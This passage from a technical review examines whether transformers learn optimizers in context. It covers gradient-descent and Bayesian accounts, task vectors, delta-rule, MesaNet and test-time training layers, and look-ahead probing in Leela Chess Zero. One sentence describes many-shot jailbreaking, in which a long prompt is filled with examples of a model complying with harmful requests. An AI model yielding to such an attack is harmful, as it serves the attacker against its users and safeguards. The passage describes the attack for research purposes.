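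Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, but their results support this only for attention outputs, where an untrained model had the highest score on four of the five datasets. For attention weights, the trained model had the highest score on three of the five, and on one of those it scored 0.31 against 0.05 for the best untrained model. The scores for attention outputs are therefore useless as evidence of a learned optimizer, though those for attention weights may contain a weak signal.

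They also identified a difference in how information flows, which they call layer causality. In-context learning happens in a forward pass, where layer 5 can use only what layers 1 to 4 have computed. In fine-tuning, the update to layer 5 depends on the error at the model's output, and therefore on every later layer as well.

Deutch and colleagues designed a version of fine-tuning that avoids this problem. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token and updates that layer alone to improve the prediction. Over all six datasets, this raised the similarity to prompting from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights. The scores are still low, and the improvement might be due to the new method's larger updates.

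None of this affects the results on regression networks. Those results concern the gradient for a small linear model's weights, which has a simple formula, whereas Dai and colleagues meant the gradient for the transformer's own weights. Deutch and colleagues think that using "gradient descent" for both has caused confusion.

### Order, outputs and activations

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) make a related complaint in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They doubt that training on text produces weights like those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. They calculate that in a model the size of LLaMa-7B, the construction's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices have far fewer. But rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing what a linear attention layer computes, which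 weakens their argument.

Shen and colleagues' argument about the order of examples is better. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the gradients from all the examples before it takes a step, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMa-7B with eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on the order if it takes the examples one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments. However, Shen and colleagues had also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two common variants, and the prompted model was still considerably more sensitive. Even so, sensitivity to order doesn't rule out gradient descent within the forward pass, because a stack of layers that takes gradient steps with a causal mask will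 usually depend on the order too.

Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer, where they guessed a small inner model might be. Two prompts with the same examples in different orders had more of these tokens in common than a prompted model and a fine-tuned one. However, most pairs of fine-tuned models with different learning rates or training times also had few tokens in common, so a small overlap doesn't by itself show that in-context learning differs from fine-tuning.

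After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMa-7B classified 42% of news articles correctly. It needed 512 to reach 69%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), two of whom worked on the earlier study, repeated the comparison on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models in *IA2*. Prompting and fine-tuning produced fairly similar activations near the first and last layers but different ones in the middle. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce the activations it has when examples are in the prompt, then fine-tuned it. With four movie reviews as training data, its accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 65.2% for fine-tuning alone and 85.4% for prompting. The prompted activations evidently contain useful information that gradient descent on so few labels misses.

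These experiments leave little reason to believe that a prompted model fine-tunes itself. Some layers might still run gradient descent on a small model stored in the activations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test every part of the network where such a model might be, but no one in this debate has shown that one exists in a network trained on ordinary text.

### Retrieval of a known task

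The other accounts of in-context learning differ in what they predict when someone swaps the labels in the examples, calling good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive":

| Account | How the examples help | Prediction for swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The model fits the mapping from inputs to labels | With enough examples, it gives the swapped labels |
| Task retrieval | They indicate which familiar task the user wants | It keeps giving the usual labels, unless the swapped task is also familiar |
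| Task vector | The model condenses them into one vector that sets the task | It gives the swapped labels only if one vector can express the swap |
| Induction heads | The model copies what followed similar text earlier in the prompt | It copies the swapped labels |
| Mixture | The model retrieves familiar tasks and learns unfamiliar ones | The result depends on the model, the task and the number of examples |

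Task retrieval has a precise version in terms of Bayesian inference. Suppose that a model learned many tasks $\tau$ in training, and its prompt contains examples $e_1, e_2, \dots$ The ideal prediction averages over the tasks, each weighted by how well it explains the examples:

$$p(y\mid x, e_1, e_2, \dots) = \sum_\tau p(y\mid x,\tau)\,p(\tau\mid e_1, e_2, \dots),\qquad p(\tau\mid e_1, e_2, \dots)\propto p(\tau)\prod_i p(e_i\mid\tau)$$

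Suppose the model initially assigns a 10% probability to a sentiment task and 90% to a topic task, and each example is ten times as likely under the sentiment task. The sentiment task's probability rises to 53% after one example, 92% after two and 99% after three. A few examples are enough because the model only has to choose between tasks it can already do.

According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), Xie and colleagues showed in 2022 that an ideal predictor behaves this way if its training data come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random sequence generators with an unobserved internal state. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the examples are enough to tell the tasks apart, and it doesn't cover arbitrary natural-language prompts.

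Weighing stored tasks by how well they fit the prompt is a limited form of selection, because training already supplied all the candidates. This can overlap with gradient descent, since Bayesian inference specifies which answer is best and gradient descent is one way to reach an answer. For example, ridge regression with the right penalty gives the Bayesian answer to the noisy regression problems described earlier, and a network could approximate it with gradient steps.

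Min and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence for retrieval. They scrambled the pairing of texts and labels, and models still did fairly well, whereas a model that learned only from the pairing would have failed. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) summarizes these experiments.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, argued that models use both task recognition, which identifies a known task, and task learning, which learns a mapping that was absent from the training data. In GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, recognition alone gave useful accuracy but didn't improve with larger models or more examples, while task learning improved with both. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during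 training, and that stronger competition correlates with worse in-context learning.

### Task vectors and attention heads

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues independently found that a single vector can replace the examples in a prompt. They ran the model on a prompt with examples, extracted a vector from its hidden states or from the outputs of certain attention heads, and added it to the model's activations on a question without examples. The model then often answered as if it had seen the examples. Hendel and colleagues call this a task vector, and Todd and colleagues a function vector. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, frontier models wrote this kind of shift into the weights of a smaller model.

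Task vectors can't replace the examples in a prompt for every task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes tests on two-way tasks, such as turning lowercase letters into uppercase and vice versa. With 10 examples in the prompt, Llama-7B did well on many of these tasks. With a task vector instead, it often found the right letter but chose the case more or less at random, so its accuracy was near 50%. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect such failures. If new tasks can change the predictions in more independent ways than the known task vectors have dimensions, no combination of those vectors can represent every new task accurately, so learning a truly new task requires another mechanism.

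Induction heads are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. When a prompt ends with "Sentiment:", such a head attends to the labels that followed "Sentiment:" in the examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled attention heads in 12 language models. Performance on prompts with a few examples depended mainly on the heads that produce function vectors, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

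Yang and colleagues searched separately for the attention heads responsible for recognition and learning. Each possible label corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. A recognition head writes mostly along these directions, which makes all the labels more likely than other words, while a learning head raises the probability of the correct label relative to the others. In Llama3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads corresponded roughly to the top 20% of recognition heads, but only to the top 50% of learning heads. So induction heads seem mainly to help the model identify the possible labels. This makes the mixture account more plausible, but it doesn't show that the learning heads optimize anything, since a head can raise the probability of the correct label by comparing the query with similar examples.

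### Learning something new

If a task could have appeared in a model's training data, the model may answer correctly by retrieval. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by replacing some of the words in each prompt. In one version the replacements are consistent, so that "love" always becomes "today", and in the other each occurrence gets a new random replacement. The unreplaced words help retrieval equally in both versions, but only the consistent version has a pattern to learn. The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was with consistent replacements than with random ones, with 20 examples in the prompt.

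| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (SST-2) | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Amazon reviews | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Pronoun resolution (WinoGrande) | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

With 50 examples, Llama's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 82.6% with consistent replacements and 72.5% with random ones, so the difference grew to 10.1 points. The gaps were about the same size for a model with 70 billion weights as for the one with 8 billion. The models clearly learned something from the prompt, at least on the reviews, but they could have done so without mapping "today" to "love", because associating "today" with positive reviews would be enough. The experiment is good evidence of adaptation, but it doesn't show whether any optimization was involved.

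Tests with swapped labels have given mixed results. According to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the swapped label 51.6% of the time on one set of movie reviews and 52.6% on another, barely above chance. But all the models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) learned swapped labels, including some that don't use attention. The two papers used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. A mixture of retrieval and learning could also produce either result.

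Models still adapted poorly to harder material in early 2026. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from a supplied text, and GPT-5.1, the best model in the comparison, solved 23.7% of them. A model could adapt this well with or without an inner optimizer. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyses how a model could handle an unfamiliar task without learning it from scratch, by breaking it into subtasks that it knows from training.

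### Neighbours, errors and beliefs

A few studies bear more directly on optimization because they test which procedure a model's answers resemble. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave the same examples to three language models and to two simple classifiers, logistic regression and nearest neighbours. They treat logistic regression as representative of gradient descent. Nearest neighbours takes a vote among the most similar examples and does no optimization.

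With 10 examples of news classification, all five systems were 88% or 89% accurate, and the language models agreed slightly more often with nearest neighbours than with the classifier trained by gradient descent. This is weak evidence against gradient descent. Narnoli and Surdeanu chose the examples for their similarity to each test question, so every example was a near neighbour, and they acknowledge that a nonlinear classifier trained by gradient descent might have matched better. On SST-2, the language models scored between 90% and 93% and the classifiers 72% and 73%, presumably because the language models could already classify reviews by sentiment.

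The best evidence in favour of something like gradient descent comes from psycholinguistics. People who have just read "the teacher gave the student a book" are more likely to use the same sentence structure themselves. This tendency is stronger when the structure is unusual for the verb, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that if people learn from their prediction errors, a more surprising sentence should cause a larger update, whereas keeping a recent structure active in memory would not produce this pattern. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports the inverse frequency effect in language models too. According to Narnoli and Surdeanu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found the effect and interpreted it as a sign of implicit error-driven learning, as in gradient descent.

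But counting produces the same pattern. Suppose that a model estimates the probability $p$ of a structure from $n$ earlier observations. When the structure occurs once more, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{np+1}{n+1} = p+\frac{1-p}{n+1}$$

The estimate $p$ changes in proportion to the error $1-p$. With $n = 9$, an estimate of 0.1 rises by 0.09, while an estimate of 0.9 rises by 0.01. The formula is also an exact Bayesian update for a suitable prior. The inverse frequency effect is therefore evidence against accounts in which surprise makes no difference, but it can't distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian inference.

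Measurements of models' internal activations also support the Bayesian account. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every token. Linear probes on the residual stream explained 83% to 99% of the variance in these probabilities at the best layers. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activations in the part of the residual stream that the probes had identified. The models' predictions stayed about as good as before when the replacements encoded appropriate probabilities, but control replacements made them much worse. The models therefore use this information, although the experiment doesn't show how they compute it.

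*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a Bayesian model in which examples supply evidence about a concept, and adding a vector to the language model's activations changes the concept's prior probability. The Bayesian model also predicts how many examples are needed before behaviour changes abruptly, including in many-shot jailbreaking, where an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

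Models are much less Bayesian when they have to revise explicit beliefs in context. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they do so. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that open models can represent new meanings defined in a prompt and still fail at simple tasks that depend on them. The best closed reasoning models in the study were also unreliable on such tasks.

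## Network layers designed to learn while they read

Some newer architectures have a learning rule built into their layers. Each of these layers keeps a small model in its activations and trains it on the tokens as they arrive. By contrast, nobody has yet shown that an ordinary language model runs gradient descent on its prompt. Most of the newer designs grew out of attempts to fix weaknesses in linear attention's memory.

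### The delta rule

For each token, linear attention adds $vk^T$ to its fast-weight matrix $S$, where $k$ and $v$ are the token's key and value, and it outputs $Sq$ for a query $q$. If two keys are similar, a query equal to one also retrieves part of the other's value.

Suppose the first token has the key $(1, 0)$ and the value 2, and the second has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the value 4. The dot product of the keys is 0.6. Multiplying each key by its value and adding the results gives $S = (4.4,\ 3.2)$, so the first key returns 4.4 instead of 2, and the second returns 5.2 instead of 4.

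The delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues put in place of the addition, looks up what the memory already returns for the new key and writes only a correction:

$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^T$$

This is one step of gradient descent. Take the squared error in recalling $v$ from $k$ as the inner loss:

$$\ell(S) = \tfrac12\lVert v - Sk\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla\ell(S) = -(v-Sk)\,k^T$$

A step of size $\beta$ against this gradient gives the rule. After the step, the error on the new pair is

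$$v - S_{\text{new}}k = (1-\beta\lVert k\rVert^2)\,(v-Sk)$$

For a key of length one, $\beta = 1$ removes the error completely and $\beta = 0.5$ halves it.

In the example, with $\beta = 1$ and an empty memory, the first write stores $(2, 0)$. The second key then returns 1.2, which is 2.8 too low, so the rule adds $2.8 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ and $S$ becomes $(3.68,\ 2.24)$.

| Method | $S$ | First key (should return 2) | Second key (should return 4) |
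|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (4.4, 3.2) | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Delta rule | (3.68, 2.24) | 3.68 | 4 |
| Delta rule, second pass over both pairs | (2.60, 3.05) | 2.60 | 4 |
| Least squares | (2, 3.5) | 2 | 4 |

The layer now recalls the newest pair exactly, but the write has made its recall of the older pair less accurate, because the inner loss covers only the newest pair. More passes over the text would correct this, but the layer reads it only once.

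The delta rule is also better at replacing a value. If the same key comes first with the value 2 and later with 5, addition returns 7, while the delta rule with $\beta = 1$ returns 5. The network computes $\beta$ from each token's vector, so it can learn during training which tokens should overwrite the memory, and how strongly. Widrow and Hoff published the rule in 1960, long before these networks existed, and it is one of the most common algorithms in signal processing.

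If a new key is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, $Sk$ is zero and the delta rule with $\beta = 1$ writes exactly what linear attention would. If all its keys were perpendicular to each other, a layer would take a gradient step at every token and still end up with a plain lookup table. The layer always runs the optimization, but how much this adds to simple storage depends on the keys that training produces.

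### Inner loss, inner model and inner optimizer

A large family of layers differs from the delta rule in only a few choices. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, describe the whole family as layers that memorize and then retrieve. To memorize, a layer fits a function $m$ to the keys and values it has read so far:

$$m_t \approx \arg\min_{m}\ \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\gamma_i\,\lVert v_i - m(k_i)\rVert^2$$

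The layer retrieves by applying $m_t$ to the query. The designer chooses how much each pair counts ($\gamma_i$), what kind of function $m$ is, and the algorithm used to fit it.

| Layer | Inner model | Inner loss | Inner optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Matrix | Squared error on all pairs so far | One gradient step from zero |
| DeltaNet (the delta rule) | Matrix | Squared error on the newest pair | One gradient step per token |
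| Gated DeltaNet | Matrix | The same, plus a penalty on large entries | One gradient step per token |
| Test-time training layer | Linear model or small neural network | Squared error on a batch of tokens | One gradient step per batch |
| Mesa-layer | Matrix | Squared error on all pairs, with older ones discounted, plus a penalty | Solver run to the optimum |
| Softmax attention | A constant, fitted separately for each query | Squared error, weighted by similarity to the query | None (the formula gives the answer) |

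Linear attention's place in this table is debatable. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) derive the same additive update from a different loss, $-v^TSk$, which has no minimum because a larger $S$ can always lower it. The delta rule's place is clearer because the size of each write depends on the current error.

A layer can belong to this family without being an optimizer in the sense used here. Softmax attention, in the last row, returns the solution to a regression problem without improving a candidate solution step by step. Similarly, the average of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest total squared distance to them, but a program can compute it without searching for it.

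Most recent designs also let their memory decay. Gated DeltaNet multiplies $S$ by a factor between 0 and 1 before each write. With a constant factor of 0.99, a stored value would lose half its strength after 69 tokens, even if nothing overwrote it. Wang and colleagues show that this decay amounts to penalizing large weights in the inner loss. According to *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), Gated DeltaNet clears its memory more flexibly than DeltaNet and forms associations better than Mamba2, a recurrent model that decays its memory but doesn't correct errors. Kimi Delta Attention gives each component of the key its own decay factor, so it can keep some kinds of information longer than others. But *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that a single number $\beta$ still controls the size of each correction.

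Wang and colleagues showed the value of forgetting using layers with no trained weights. They generated sequences of 256 vectors whose dynamics changed a quarter of the way through, and had each layer predict the next vector. Linear attention did worst. Exact least squares still had a high error long after the change, because it counted the old pairs as much as the new ones. Softmax attention adapted quickly, because the old keys no longer resembled the current query.

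The step size $\beta$ is another design choice. With $\beta = 1$ and a key whose squared length is 3, the delta rule would turn an error of 1 into −2. The Longhorn layer prevents this by setting $\beta = \delta/(1+\delta\lVert k\rVert^2)$, which multiplies the error by $1/(1+\delta\lVert k\rVert^2)$, so it never overshoots. Other designs change the inner model. *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) stores several matrices instead of one and chooses among them separately for each component of the output, partly according to which has been predicting best.

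### Test-time training layers

In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) allow the inner model to be any neural network. Its weights $W$ are the layer's memory. For each token $x_t$, the layer computes three vectors with trained matrices, much like the keys, values and queries of attention, and uses the first two as a training example:

$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_Kx_t;\,W) - \theta_Vx_t\rVert^2, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\ell(W_{t-1};\,x_t)$$

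The output is $f(\theta_Qx_t; W_t)$. Sun and colleagues tested a version with a linear model inside, TTT-Linear, and one with a two-layer network, TTT-MLP.

They call this the inner loop. The outer loop is the ordinary training of the whole language model. It adjusts the $\theta$ matrices, the starting weights $W_0$ and the inner learning rate so that the model predicts text better. Since the forward pass already contains a gradient step, the outer loop has to compute gradients of gradients.

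The optimization in these layers can be measured directly. In the first three layers of a model with 125 million weights, each step reduced the inner loss on the current token. Tokens later in the sequence had losses further below what the starting weights would have given.

Updating the weights after every token is slow on current chips because each gradient depends on the result of the previous step. Sun and colleagues therefore compute the gradients for 16 tokens at a time, all from the same weights. If one batch covers the whole sequence and $W_0$ is zero, a linear inner model is equivalent to linear attention. Going from a single batch of 2,048 tokens to 128 batches of 16 lowered perplexity (lower means better text prediction) from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest improvement from any change they made.

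Rearranging the arithmetic within each batch saves more time, because the chip can compute the outputs and the final weights without writing out the intermediate weights. A researcher inspecting the memory while the model processes a prompt would find a new $W$ after every 16 tokens, but not the 15 versions in between.

Titans, which Behrouz and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds momentum to such batched gradient steps, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Their later design, ATLAS, minimizes the error over a sliding window of recent tokens instead of only the newest ones. Its inner model can also be nonlinear.

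### The mesa-layer and MesaNet

The mesa-layer takes its name from mesa-optimization. Instead of taking one step per token, it finds the best possible matrix for everything read so far. The solution has the same form as ridge regression:

$$\text{output} = G\,(H+\Lambda)^{-1}q,\qquad G=\sum_i\zeta_i\,v_ik_i^T,\qquad H=\sum_i\zeta_i\,k_ik_i^T$$

The factors $\zeta_i$ discount older pairs, and $\Lambda$, which is set in training, penalizes large weights. The layer doesn't need to keep old tokens, because the solution depends on them only through the two running sums $G$ and $H$.

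MesaNet is a language model built from these layers. It uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative solver, to find a vector $q^*$ with $(H+\Lambda)q^* = q$, and returns $Gq^*$. In the two-key example, with no penalty or discounting, $G$ is $(4.4,\ 3.2)$, the same matrix that linear attention stores. If the layer takes no solver steps, $q^*$ is the query $(1, 0)$ and the answer is 4.4. The solver changes the query to $(1, -0.75)$, which has a dot product of 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, so the answer becomes exactly 2.

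The query is therefore the candidate that the layer improves step by step. The whole design depends on the optimal matrix, but the layer never constructs it explicitly.

Minimizing the inner loss exactly helps only if that loss suits the task. Suppose a key appears first with the value 2 and later with 5. Least squares without forgetting returns 3.5, while the delta rule with $\beta = 1$ returns 5, which is better if the later value was a correction. Halving the weight of the older pair raises the mesa-layer's answer to 4. An earlier version of the layer couldn't be trained with such forgetting. Its perplexity was about 3.2 points worse, and it was about ten times slower to train at 400 million weights.

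The same rules can also improve ordinary training. In the dual form, a trained layer is linear attention over its training examples. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) replaced that linear attention with the DeltaNet and MesaNet versions. The resulting optimizers for ordinary weights performed competitively with Muon, a recent alternative to the usual methods.

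### Language modelling, recall and cost

Sun and colleagues compared their layers with a transformer and with Mamba, a popular recurrent model, using models with up to 1.3 billion weights. With 2,000 tokens of context and equal computing power, TTT-Linear performed about as well as both. With 8,000 tokens, both TTT models beat Mamba. In texts of 32,000 tokens, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000, while those of the TTT models and the transformer kept improving. TTT-MLP did best with long texts but was slow in practice because it moves so much data in and out of memory.

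The MesaNet comparison is more informative about the inner optimizer because only the sequence layer differed between models. All had a billion weights and were trained on the same text in the same order, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. Average perplexity across six text collections was 14.05 for DeltaNet, 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet and 13.79 for MesaNet, which roughly matched the transformer. The table shows accuracy in percent on three groups of tasks.

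| Layer | Reasoning that needs long context | Recall of facts from a supplied text | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 44.3 | 39.6 | 7.3 |
| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| Mesa-layer | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Softmax attention, last 1,024 tokens only | 45.7 | 40.8 | 6.7 |
| Softmax attention, full context | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

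Softmax attention is far ahead on recall. Going from gated linear attention, which doesn't correct its errors, to an exact solution gains 2.2 points, while the gap to softmax attention is 12.7 points. The main limit seems to be the inner model rather than the optimizer. Lee and colleagues blame the memory's fixed size and the use of a single matrix, whose output is always linear in the query. Their layer with several matrices narrows the gap.

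Despite their equal overall perplexities, most of the recurrent models predicted the first 64 or so tokens of a text better than the transformer did, but the transformer predicted later tokens better. MesaNet kept its lead for more than 512 tokens. On texts much longer than those in training, the transformer and DeltaNet failed badly, while MesaNet and Gated DeltaNet still performed well. So did plain attention limited to the last 1,024 tokens, which learns nothing as it reads. Many popular reasoning benchmarks don't test long-range memory, since a model that could attend to only four tokens did almost as well on them as the full transformer.

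Better inner optimization doesn't always make a better language model. *OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the delta rule a separate step size for each component of the key, adjusted as the model reads. At 340 million weights, this improved recall by 32% over DeltaNet. At 1.3 billion weights, it reduced the paper's measure of the error left after each write by 39%, but perplexity and average scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same.

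MesaNet's gains also require more computation, since a mesa-layer running $n$ solver steps does roughly $n$ times the arithmetic of gated linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues trained with 30 steps, but at inference the layer could stop as soon as the answer was accurate enough. This reduced the average to about nine steps with no loss of quality. The number of steps varied with the text, and one or two heads in each layer needed more as the sequence grew. Text generation was still competitive in speed because moving data takes more time than arithmetic during generation.

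### Released models

Some of the largest open-weight models now use delta-rule layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025 with 80 billion weights, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of standard attention. *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* reports that the model runs more than ten times faster on contexts of over 32,000 tokens. Alibaba kept the ratio in its Qwen3.5 models, which began to appear in February 2026. The model card of the smallest, with 0.8 billion weights, lists six groups of layers, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, as quoted in Trilogy AI's *Qwen 3.5 Brings Native Multimodality and Long Context to Small Open Models*. The larger ones also use Gated DeltaNet in 75% of their layers, according to Marie's *Qwen3.5 Medium Models* (2026).

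The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi Delta Attention for its 2025 model Kimi Linear, then used it in Kimi K3. Kimi (2026) describes K3 as built on this layer, with 2.8 trillion weights and a context of a million tokens. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 delta-rule layers out of 93 in both K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro, which followed in November. Raschka also lists the layer in another open model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The makers of the leading closed models don't publish their architectures, so those models may or may not use something similar.

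All of these models keep some softmax attention, which fits the results on recall. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that a delta-rule head in K3 stores a 128 by 128 matrix. A standard attention head with keys and values of 128 numbers each would use the same space after 64 tokens. The matrix can keep at most 128 associations fully separate, in a context that may run to a million tokens, but the attention layers can still look up individual tokens. Kimi Team's *Kimi Linear* reports that combining the two kinds of layer outperforms full attention in fair comparisons, though this result doesn't isolate the effect of the delta rule.

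### The inner objective and how long the learning lasts

In every layer with a built-in optimizer, the designers chose squared error as the inner loss and the method for reducing it. Training determined what that error measures, because the trained weights set the keys, values and queries, and usually the forgetting and the step sizes. The prompt supplies only the data. Sun and colleagues describe training, the outer loop, as selecting one task from a family of possible tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly write that training discovers the objectives in MesaNet but not the optimizers.

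These inner objectives differ from the training objective, which is to predict the next token. Zhou and colleagues' larger model had a lower inner error but made no better predictions. The inner objective measures only how well one vector can be used to retrieve another within a single layer, and it doesn't rank the model's possible answers or plans. A network made of such layers contains many small optimizers, but that is little evidence of whether the network as a whole pursues a goal. Researchers would have to study that question in the same way as for any other network.

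The learned state normally lasts for one sequence, and the next sequence starts from the same initial weights. The forgetting factors may erase much of the state before the sequence ends. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, compare this state to short-term memory held in the connections between neurons, while the slow weights stay fixed after training.

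A company that serves a model can save the state and reuse it for later requests that begin with the same text. This is simple with standard attention, because the cache has a separate entry for each token and can be cut off wherever two texts diverge. A fast-weight matrix mixes all the tokens, so the company has to save copies at chosen points. Kimi says its delta-rule layers posed new challenges for this kind of caching, and it wrote its own implementation. In coding work, more than 90% of the input to its service now comes from the cache. A saved state depends only on the model and the text that produced it, so reusing it gives the same result as reading that text again.

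## Look-ahead and planning inside chess and Sokoban networks

Engineers wrote the optimization into the layers of DeltaNet and MesaNet. The closest evidence of planning inside trained networks comes from two other networks, one that plays chess and one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Their designers built in no planning procedure, so if these networks plan, they learned to do so in training.

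Games suit this question because hand-written programs show what planning involves, and researchers usually know the correct continuation. A network looks ahead if it computes something about future moves and uses it to choose the current one. Search also requires the network to generate several lines of play, evaluate them and select one.

### A chess engine without its search program

In Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine that relies on a neural network, a network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, normally uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the policy network, the part that suggests moves, without the search program. Given a position, the policy network assigns a probability to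 every legal move in a single forward pass.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can attend to every other. A move's final score depends only on the vectors at the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. The squares of a future move are therefore the natural place to look for any computation about that move.

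A bot that uses only a slightly smaller version of the network, without tree search, has reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. This doesn't show that the network looks ahead, because it was trained to reproduce the move preferences that an earlier network had reached with tree search. Such training tends to produce what Millidge calls an amortized optimizer, which could play well by using many learned patterns.

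### Three tests for look-ahead

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

Their first test was activation patching. For each puzzle, a program tried small changes to the position, such as removing a pawn. It kept one that made the best move much worse in Leela's evaluation but hardly changed the output of a much weaker network. The researchers then patched activations from this altered position into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

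The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the landing square of the first move, which the network uses to produce its answer, mattered most in the late layers. In between, the landing square of the third move had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, patching it lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from these three squares, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

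The second test concerned attention heads. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often passes information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the attention coefficient between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 coefficients together.

Another 78 of the network's 360 heads attend along the lines on which knights, bishops or rooks move. If the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, such interventions lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. The piece isn't on that square yet, so the network seems to compute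 what the piece could do from there.

For the third test, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe with the same form as an attention score. Given the landing square of the first move, it predicts the landing square of the third. A second probe predicts the starting square of the piece that makes the third move. After layer 12, the first probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

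### How the researchers chose the positions

The 92% figure applies to a filtered set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They dropped every puzzle in which a network with only 390,000 weights gave any of the winning side's moves more than 10% probability, since simple patterns might be enough to solve it. They also dropped puzzles in which Leela gave any of these moves less than 50%, because they wouldn't know which future moves to look for if Leela had missed the solution. The small network also had to give the opponent's expected reply at least 50%, because otherwise the third move would depend on an uncertain reply and no probe could predict it well. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in 40.

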